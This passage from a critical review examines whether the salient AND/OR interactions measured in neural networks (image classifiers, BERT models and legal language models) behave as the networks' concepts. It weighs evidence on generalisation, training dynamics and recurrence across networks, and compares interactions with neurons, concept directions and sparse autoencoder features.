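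*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition but adds a term to the training objective that encourages or suppresses interactions of chosen orders. Networks steered towards low orders generalised and resisted attacks better, while those steered towards high orders fitted the training data better and captured more of the structure of objects. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers deliberately changed the orders.

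Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, studied groups in the ordinary sense. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number, and it averages the predictions of several networks drawn from these distributions. Across these draws, the variance of the effects grew roughly exponentially with order, as it does with noisy inputs. High-order interactions were also much weaker in Bayesian networks than in standard ones.

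They interpret this as a tendency not to learn complex concepts. But in two of their three comparisons, they made one network from the other by adding or removing the uncertainty in the weights, without further training, so the difference in those cases can't come from learning. Averaging over ten sets of weights may instead smooth away effects that depend on the exact weights.

### Training a second network

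The second-network test from the *Technical Report* checks more directly whether an interaction is general, because it shows whether the same interaction appears in a network trained on other data.

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared two VGG-16 image classifiers, each trained on half of the training set of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

They shared over 70% of the effect for single variables but only 32.75% for groups of six. They also shared more of the positive effect than of the negative. After eight of the 256 passes through the training data, nearly all the interaction strength was in single variables and pairs, which already generalised well.

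Comparing 70% with 33% requires a chance level for each order. As with the language models, single variables may often match by chance while groups of six rarely do, so 33% for groups of six could be the more impressive result. The search for shared interactions inflates both figures, as the comparison of different networks showed.

The two networks also differ in their starting weights, and even networks trained on the same digits from different starting weights differed in many of their interactions. To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers could train a third network on the first half from new starting weights. If it also shared only 33% of the first network's six-variable effect, poor generalisation to new images would not explain the low figure.

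### How interactions change during training

Zhang, Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks learn interactions in two phases. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, confirmed the pattern in image classifiers, a language model and a network for 3D objects. Before training, when the weights are random, interactions among medium-sized groups of variables have most of the total strength. In the first phase, interactions among medium and large groups weaken, and those among small groups strengthen. In the second, the network gradually learns interactions among larger and larger groups. The second phase begins at about the time the gap between the training loss and the test loss starts to widen, the usual sign of overfitting.

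These curves show relative strength. The researchers divide by the overall strength at each point in training, because a network's outputs grow as it trains. The curve for large groups can therefore fall even if their absolute effects don't shrink.

Ren and colleagues also offer a theory of why this happens. They treat training as an attempt to learn a fixed set of true interactions despite noise in the weights, and assume the noise fades as training goes on. In their slides for the paper, the noise for a group of k variables has variance 2^k · σ². Averaging over this noise is equivalent to adding a penalty of 2^k · σ² times the square of the group's learned effect, so the penalty for a group of six is 32 times that for a single variable with an effect of the same size.

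A simplified case shows how strongly this favours small groups. Suppose there is only one true interaction, and the network can represent it only with the correct group. All k of its variables are visible in a fraction 2^(−k) of the masked versions. Balancing the fit against the penalty gives

learned effect = true effect / (1 + 4^k · σ²)

| Noise σ² | Single variable | Group of three | Group of six |
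|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 61% | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 99% | 71% |

Each cell gives the learned effect as a percentage of the true one. As the noise falls, the network learns the single variable first and the group of six last, though both are equally real. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar delay when they trained a small network to reproduce a single AND of known size among ten variables. The network learned small ANDs directly, but for large ones it first learned a mixture of smaller groups and later removed them.

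The theory explains why networks learn interactions among large groups of variables late, but not why these interactions should generalise badly, since it treats them as part of the correct answer from the start. The *Technical Report* also divides training into three phases instead of two. In the middle phase, the network learns increasingly complex interactions while the test loss is still falling. Overfitting comes later, so growth in these interactions is not in itself a sign of overfitting.

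### Telling general interactions from the rest

Cheng and colleagues propose that the strength of generalisable interactions falls as the groups of input variables get larger. They suggest that the strength of non-generalisable interactions follows a "spindle" shape, small for single variables, largest for medium groups and small again for the largest.

Ten variables form 10 single-variable groups, 252 groups of five and one group of ten. If every group has a random effect of the same typical size, the total strength at each order is proportional to the number of groups of that order, so it peaks at medium orders and produces the spindle. Cheng and colleagues model an untrained network with such random effects.

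If the model is right, an untrained network should fail the sparsity test badly. With ten variables and normally distributed effects of equal spread, more than 80% of the interactions would exceed 5% of the largest. This prediction would partly make up for the lack of an untrained control in the sparsity experiments. But someone still needs to run that control, because Cheng and colleagues report the total strength of interactions at each order, which doesn't show how many are salient.

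Two experiments tested the spindle in trained networks, one by adding random noise to the weights and the other by making adversarial changes to the images. In both, the new interactions formed a spindle, which grew with more noise. The total strengths of a network's interactions were then fitted with the sum of a declining curve and a spindle. As noise was added, the spindle grew while the declining curve hardly changed.

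This shows that the method can detect noise the researchers added. It is weaker evidence about interactions a network learns by itself, because the method separates two shapes without testing whether any particular interaction recurs in new data. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that an interaction in the declining part may fail to generalise, and that one in the spindle may generalise.

### Samples that confuse one network and not another

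Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples*, found that during overfitting, large interactions emerge mainly on a minority of samples, where strong positive and negative effects largely cancel. They call these confusing samples and identify them by the average order of their interactions, weighted by strength. Many are also hard to classify, but the network is confident about some of them.

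Two networks with similar accuracy usually had quite different confusing samples. To find out why, the researchers exchanged parts of networks. They gave two copies of the image classifier ResNet-56 the same first nine layers from a trained network, then trained the copies on separate sets of 1,000 photographs. The copies had similar confusing samples. Copies with different early layers did not, even when they were trained on the same photographs. Sharing only the first layer was enough to make the confusing samples similar. Changing the later layers or the architecture above the early layers had much less effect. Exchanging the first block of a small language model gave similar results.

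If the starting weights of the early layers determine which photographs have complex interactions, those interactions are a poor guide to what the photographs contain or what the task requires. This is a problem for defining concepts as salient interactions, because these interactions are salient and would count as concepts.

The masking method may explain part of the result for images. The researchers mask features inside the network, and those features depend on its early layers. Two networks with different early layers may therefore respond differently because the masked features differ. Repeating the experiment but masking pixels instead would show how much this matters.

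### Are large interactions less general, or just harder to measure?

In all these results, large groups of input variables are less stable and less widely shared than small ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that complex interactions generalise poorly. However, the formula amplifies errors more for large groups, which could produce much the same pattern.

Ordinary measurement error is probably minor, because a trained image classifier gives the same output, apart from rounding, every time it runs on the same masked picture. Small differences between networks matter more, because two networks could behave almost identically and still seem to have different interactions among large groups of input variables.

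The growth in adversarial sensitivity fits this explanation. With each added variable, independent changes in the outputs would multiply the typical change in an effect by about 1.4, and the worst possible combination of changes would double it. If Li and Zhang's score reflects the size of the change, its growth of about 1.8-fold lies between these two rates.

The sparsity of salient interactions seems to count against the idea that they come from random irregularities in a network's outputs. Irregularities of 0.05 would give interactions among six variables a typical error of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.2, about 130 of the 210 groups of six would be salient by chance, whereas Zhang and colleagues found an average of at most 79 salient interactions, of all sizes, in any model. But the tolerance in their fit may absorb irregularities of this size, and possibly some real interactions too. The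 rise of large groups in late training is also inconclusive, since an overfitted network may simply have less regular outputs.

Planting rules of known size in the training images would separate the two explanations. A researcher could add small markers to the photographs and define each class by a set of one, three or six markers that must all be present. Each rule would appear equally often in both halves of the data, so every rule would be general by design. After training a network on each half, the researcher would first check that both networks apply the six-marker rule correctly to new pictures, including pictures with only five of the markers. If they do, but the second-network test still finds the six-marker interaction less often than the one-marker effect, the test is biased against large groups. If it finds both equally often, the low figure for natural photographs probably reflects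 a real difference.

For natural photographs, the researcher could train many networks on each half of the training images and average their outputs before computing the pure AND effects. Averaging 32 networks would reduce the error for a group of six variables to that of a single variable in one network. If the share of large interactions found in both halves then rose, differences between individual networks had been hiding the shared interactions. If the share stayed near a third, the large interactions would depend on the particular training images. If the large interactions mostly disappeared from both averages, they were specific to individual networks, as the results on confusing samples suggest.

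## Judging whether the interactions are a network's vocabulary of concepts

If a network passed all four tests with every control in place, its salient interactions would be stable regularities in how its output responds to masking. Calling them the network's concepts is a stronger claim. People use a concept to recognise new cases by what they contain, and they build larger concepts out of smaller ones. If a network "encodes" concepts, something inside it should also correspond to them. A network's concepts may not have to make sense to people, because it could rely on a useful distinction that nobody has a word for.

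Chen and colleagues set aside whether the interactions are a network's concepts, on the grounds that nobody can define human concepts mathematically. Li and Zhang's four requirements are a practical substitute for a definition. Failing them is evidence against the claim that the interactions are concepts, but passing them isn't enough to establish it, because a plain weighted sum of input parts can pass too.

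### Parts and kinds of things

The face classifier in the recurrence tests detects eyeglasses, but none of its nine input parts is a pair of eyeglasses. If the network has a concept of eyeglasses, it can only appear in the effects of groups of parts, such as the left eye and the nose. Those two regions contain one side of the frame and the bridge, but also skin, shadows and a certain distance between the eye and the nose. The interaction effect does not show which of these matters.

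Ren and colleagues describe a related limit. The pixels that form a head in a picture of a cat probably form no recognizable part of a picture of a bus, so the same group of pixels would have an effect near zero there. The group is therefore a location in one picture, and a person has to label it "head". The problem is smaller for words, since "green" is the same word in every sentence, although "hand" can still mean a worker or a part of the body.

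Using finer parts helps only a little. Splitting the eye region into lens, frame and skin adds two variables, which quadruples the number of runs. No division of the picture can separate the colour of the frame from its shape, because both occupy the same pixels.

A better remedy is to change the baseline values, since the formula doesn't require the stand-in for a part to represent its absence. A researcher could replace each region with the same person's face without glasses, and the effect of the left eye and nose would then measure what the glasses add in both places together. Using glasses of another colour as the stand-in would isolate colour. The interaction would then refer to a specific difference, which comes much closer to naming a concept, but the researcher has to think of the concept first.

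*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), another paper from Zhang's group, gives a simple example of changing a part's content. A legal language model judged a case in which two men robbed a man called Andy. When the researchers changed Andy's occupation from "a judge" to "a volunteer", the effect of the interaction between the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" fell from 0.22 to 0.06, and the model's judgment changed from "Robbery" to "Not mentioned". The parts were in the same places both times, so the difference must come from what they contained. The interaction helped to locate something the model responds to, and the changed judgment confirms this without relying on the interaction formula.

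### Behaviour and what happens inside

A lookup table of a network's 1,024 outputs for one sample would have exactly the same interactions as the network, but few people would say the table encodes concepts.

Zhang and colleagues reply that interactions belong to the whole network and that one shouldn't expect to find them in particular neurons. This position is coherent, since we say that someone knows an idiom because of how they use it, without looking for the idiom in their brain. But on this reading the claim is only about behaviour, and it is also true of the lookup table. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that interactions may be more fundamental to a network's representations than neurons are, and that claim does need evidence from inside the network.

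Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) made the group's best attempt to provide some in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, where they tracked interactions from layer to layer. An intermediate layer produces a long list of numbers, so it has no single output to explain. They therefore kept the network fixed and trained a simple linear classifier on each layer's numbers to do the same task as the network. They used the classifier's log odds as the layer's output and computed AND and OR interactions from it in the usual way.

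They then compared each layer with the final output. If a group has effects of the same sign in both places, the smaller effect counts as shared and the rest as either forgotten or new. If the signs differ, nothing is shared. Here is a made-up example for three pairs of image patches:

| Pair | Effect at the layer | Effect at the final output | Shared | Forgotten later | New later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
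| Eye, nose | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ear, grass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nose, mouth | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The layer already has half of the final interaction strength (2 out of 4), and Cheng and colleagues call this fraction the layer's completeness. Half of the layer's own strength (2 out of 4) will later disappear, and they call this fraction its redundancy.

They applied this to image classifiers for digits and small photographs, and to two BERT-type models for film reviews. Early and middle layers already had most of the interactions the final output would use, along with many it wouldn't. Redundancy usually rose and then fell, so the later layers seem mainly to have removed interactions. The exception was groups of many variables, which didn't reach high completeness even in late layers.

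Training a linear classifier on each layer's features can reveal differences that inputs and outputs alone can't, because two networks with identical outputs could build up their interactions in different layers. However, the classifier shows what information can be read from a layer, and the next layer may not use that information. Even a layer with random weights can contain a good deal of readable information about the class, so running the same analysis on an untrained network would show how much of the pattern comes from training. A stronger test would be to remove from a layer the direction that its classifier relies on and check whether the matching interactions disappear from the final output.

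Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that no theory guarantees a match between salient interactions and human knowledge. They also compared networks and found that smaller groups of variables matched across them more often than larger ones. With ten variables, there are 45 possible pairs and 45 possible groups of eight, so the number of candidates can't explain a difference in how often these two sizes match. Chance could still contribute, because matches also become more likely when more of the 45 groups are salient.

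### Other building blocks

Even if only the network's behaviour matters, there are many exact ways to describe it. The parity function discussed earlier needs many ANDs but only one Fourier term. A more ordinary example is a network that recognises a face when it can see at least two of three features: eyes, nose and mouth. Described with ANDs, this rule has an effect of 1 for each of the three pairs and −2 for all three features, which only corrects for adding up the three pairs. Described with ORs, the rule also has four terms, and no mixture of ANDs and ORs can reduce it to one. A researcher who allowed rules of the form "at least two of these" would need a single term.

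Zhang and colleagues concede that other representations are possible and that a network may contain other types of pattern. They write that their explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function" and call interactions an analytical lens. This is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere in the paper that we can regard these interactions as the network's primitive inference patterns.

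The best defence of treating the interactions as concepts is that every description needs building blocks, and that ANDs and ORs are easy to understand and give short descriptions of the networks tested so far. This defence depends on how ANDs and ORs compare with other building blocks. To compare them, a researcher could fit several kinds of description to some of the masked versions of a sample, predict the network's outputs on the rest, and see which kind needs the fewest terms for the same accuracy.

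It is also hard to decide which groups to count as units. Suppose a network adds 1 to its score when a, b and c are all present, and another 1 when a, b and d are all present. The pair of a and b has an effect of zero, so it's missing from the list of interactions, even though both patterns contain it. If a concept is a piece that the network reuses in different combinations, this pair is a better candidate than either triple.

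Ren and colleagues can find such pieces by simplifying their causal graph, turning groups of variables that often occur together into new nodes. To choose the nodes, they look for the shortest total description of the nodes themselves and of all the salient interactions written in terms of them. In the example, "a and b" could become a node, and each triple would then consist of that node and one more variable. Li and Zhang's tests apply to the interactions and not to these nodes, so they don't show whether the nodes recur more reliably.

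### Meaning to people

The examples that introduce the theory are mostly idioms, such as "green hand", "take it easy" and "raining cats and dogs". They are easy to understand, but they illustrate what an interaction could be rather than what networks typically produce.

In the film review "It's just not very smart", the words "not" and "smart" form a group with an obvious meaning. The formula gives an effect in the same way to the group "just", "very" and "smart", which has no obvious meaning. With some effort a reader can invent one, perhaps that the film is clever and nothing else. Selected examples are therefore weak evidence, because people are good at finding sense in short lists of words. A better test would mix salient groups with random groups of the same size from the same sentence, and ask people to pick out the salient ones.

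Zhang and colleagues say that the phrases a language model learns may differ from human intuition. That may well be true, but it makes it harder to refute the claim that interactions are the network's concepts. If sensible interactions support the claim and strange ones are taken to show only that the network's concepts differ from ours, human judgment can't provide evidence against it.

The study of legal language models comes closest to using human judges. Each legal case had ten phrases as input variables, which sixteen legal experts and volunteers labelled as relevant to the judgment, irrelevant, or forbidden. Forbidden phrases usually described somebody else's actions. The researchers then applied a fixed rule to these labels to judge the interactions. An AND interaction was reliable if it contained at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. For an OR interaction, the reliable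 share of the effect was the proportion of its phrases that were relevant.

They tested four models on 100 cases per task and report that over half of the interactions were unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the judgment, even when the judgment was right. In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, and then Bob killed Charlie with a shovel. When the models judged Andy, 41.5% of the interaction strength was reliable in SaulLM-7B and 44.5% in BAI-Law-13B.

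The experts judged phrases, not interactions, so the study doesn't show whether people find interactions meaningful. The percentages also have to be compared with chance. In Andy's case, four phrases were relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden. If the effects were unrelated to these labels, about 40% of the strength of single phrases and ORs would be reliable, compared with 31% for AND pairs and 17% for AND triples. The models relied mostly on small groups, so their scores are not far above chance, although one case with a few large effects isn't enough to be sure.

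*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* attributes the poor match to the models' reasoning. That conclusion assumes that interactions are the units of the reasoning. If experts reject over half of the interactions while the models' answers are correct, this assumption may be wrong.

Some details of Andy's case fit this second reading. In SaulLM, the forbidden phrases "death", "with a shovel" and "injuring" had effects of −1.04, 0.93 and 0.19 on the score for "Assault". These add up to only 0.08, so together they hardly change the model's score on the full case. The study found that roughly 60% or more of the interaction effects generally cancel out, and treats this as a sign of ambiguity in the models' judgments. The cancellation could equally come from describing a fairly simple response with badly chosen components.

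### Labelled directions, neurons and features

Interactions have three main rivals as candidates for a network's concepts, and all three are inside the network.

To find a concept direction, a researcher collects inputs with and without a labelled concept, such as stripes, and computes the direction in a layer's activations that best separates them. The researcher can then check how much moving the activations along that direction changes the output.

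The label makes the concept's meaning clear from the start, but the network may not use the concept. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested this with a skin-cancer classifier trained on images without a certain microscope artifact. They added the artifact to the test images and gradually strengthened its correlation with melanoma. A linear probe, which measures how well one can predict a concept from a layer, assigned the artifact up to 12% of the total importance, although its true importance was zero. For another artifact, also absent from the tested model's training data, the score from one type of concept direction ranged from 0.5% to 11% as the researchers changed the test data. Their own method, which divides a layer's variation among all the concepts at once, gave scores below 1% in both tests.

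Interactions should be better at showing whether the network uses the artifact. If the artifact were an input variable that the network ignored, masking it would leave every output unchanged, so all its interactions would be zero whatever the correlations in the data. Unlike a labelled direction, which may have no influence on the output, an interaction has a known influence, but it may lack the clear meaning that a label provides.

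A neuron is a unit in a network, and it computes one number for each input. Researchers study what a neuron stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

Zhang and colleagues state that interactions transfer between samples and models in a way that individual neurons don't. Their experiments measure only interactions, so evidence about neurons has to come from other work. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), early studies found few direct matches between neurons, but later work identified some neurons with consistent meanings in independently trained GPT-2 models.

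*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains how that later work scored neurons. The researchers found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model trained from a different random start. They then subtracted its highest correlation with random mixtures of that model's neurons, and averaged the result over four such models. The subtraction accounts for chance matches, which the studies of shared interactions don't do. But it can also mislead. GPT2-medium had a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT2-small, possibly because the best chance match improves with model size.

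A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers often find these directions, called features, easier to interpret than neurons.

To see whether features recur, researchers train two autoencoders from different random seeds and pair up their features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a strict version of this test. Each feature has one set of weights that detects it and another that writes it back into the layer. A feature counts as shared if both sets lead to the same pairing and both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with their partners, where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. Chance matches are much less of a problem than for interactions. In a space of 768 dimensions, even the best match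 among 32,768 random directions would rarely have a cosine above 0.2. Real activations are less evenly spread, so chance matches are somewhat closer in practice.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that the share of features with a match across seeds fell from 91.8% in dictionaries of 512 features to 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing a feature carries over to autoencoders trained from other seeds. In three settings with vision models, 50, 211 and 368 of 640 sampled features passed the test in all four other autoencoders.

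Ren and colleagues provide the most direct figures on how closely interactions match across separate training runs. They trained pairs of five-layer networks on tabular data from different starting weights. For each group of variables, they compared the absolute effects in the two networks, then divided the sum of the smaller effects by the sum of the larger ones. The ratio was between 0.25 and 0.40 for normally trained networks and between 0.45 and 0.63 after adversarial training. If both networks have the same total interaction strength, a ratio of 0.25 to 0.40 means they share 40% to 57% of it.

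| Unit | What differs between the two lists | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions (Chen and colleagues) | Starting values of the fit, same BERT model | 11–21% of the 100 strongest |
| Interactions (Ren and colleagues) | Starting weights of the network | 0.25–0.40 by weighted overlap |
| Features (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*) | Seed of the autoencoder | 92%, 87% and 55%, falling with dictionary size |
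| Features (*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*) | Seed of the autoencoder, four others at once | 8%, 33% and 58% in three settings |

These numbers are on different scales, so we can't use the table to rank the units. The first and third rows are the most similar, since both repeat an analysis on the same material. In those rows, features were far more repeatable than interactions, though Chen and colleagues deliberately chose random starting values and their lists included many negligible interactions.

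Zhang and colleagues may be right about single neurons, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that interactions are generally better than units inside the network. Interactions also have a built-in advantage in comparisons between networks, because their groups of input variables match automatically across networks.

Research on features also suggests a way to think about the unstable interactions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the features that recur carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the output. The other features changed from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same low-dimensional regions of the activation space, which different autoencoders divided up differently. Similarly, in the tied descriptions of two separate words discussed earlier, the list of interactions changes but the total effect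 of the two words doesn't. In such cases, it may be better to report the joint contribution of a set of words than to call each interaction a concept.

### Evidence from outside the group

According to Chen and colleagues, over 20 papers supported the theory of interactions by 2024. Nearly all the evidence described here on recurrence, sharing between networks and consistent signs comes from Zhang's group. The main papers went through peer review at the conferences CVPR, ICML and ICLR, but reviewers don't usually rerun experiments. The group's studies also tend to use the same fitting method, similar thresholds and about ten hand-picked variables, so a problem with any of these could affect many results. The group has published code for several of the papers, which would make it fairly easy for others to repeat the tests.

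The Berkeley work on long inputs, described earlier, is the most substantial outside evidence. It supports sparsity, mostly with Fourier terms, but doesn't test whether those terms are concepts.

Others have used the formula as a practical measure. *INTER* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions about images, and treated the image and the text prompt as the only two input variables. The average absolute size of the interaction between them ranged from 0.06 to 2.10 across four models and two benchmarks. The paper takes this as proof that the models use such interactions, but almost any nonlinear function would give a value above zero.

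Their other results are more informative. On yes-or-no questions, answers with a stronger interaction were more often correct, and correctness was more closely related to the interaction than to the image or the prompt alone. Adjusting how the models choose words to give the interaction more influence improved results across six benchmarks by up to 3.4% on average over the best previous method of this kind. The formula can evidently measure something useful. But the study uses only two variables, which have just one possible interaction, so it provides no evidence about whether networks have a vocabulary of concepts.

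*Feature Interaction Interpretability* (2020), an older outside study that used a different method of detecting interactions, bears more directly on shared concepts. It compares the two strongest word pairs in an LSTM and in a BERT model, both trained to judge film reviews. One review praises an intelligent, earnest film that "drops the ball" when it explains its metaphysical point. The strongest pairs in BERT were "intelligent" with "earnest" and "drops" with "ball". In the LSTM they were "intelligent" with "metaphysical" and "metaphysical" with "point". BERT's second pair is an idiom of the kind that Zhang's group uses to explain the theory, and it came from a randomly chosen sentence. But the two models had no top pair in common, although they were 92% and 87% accurate on the same task.
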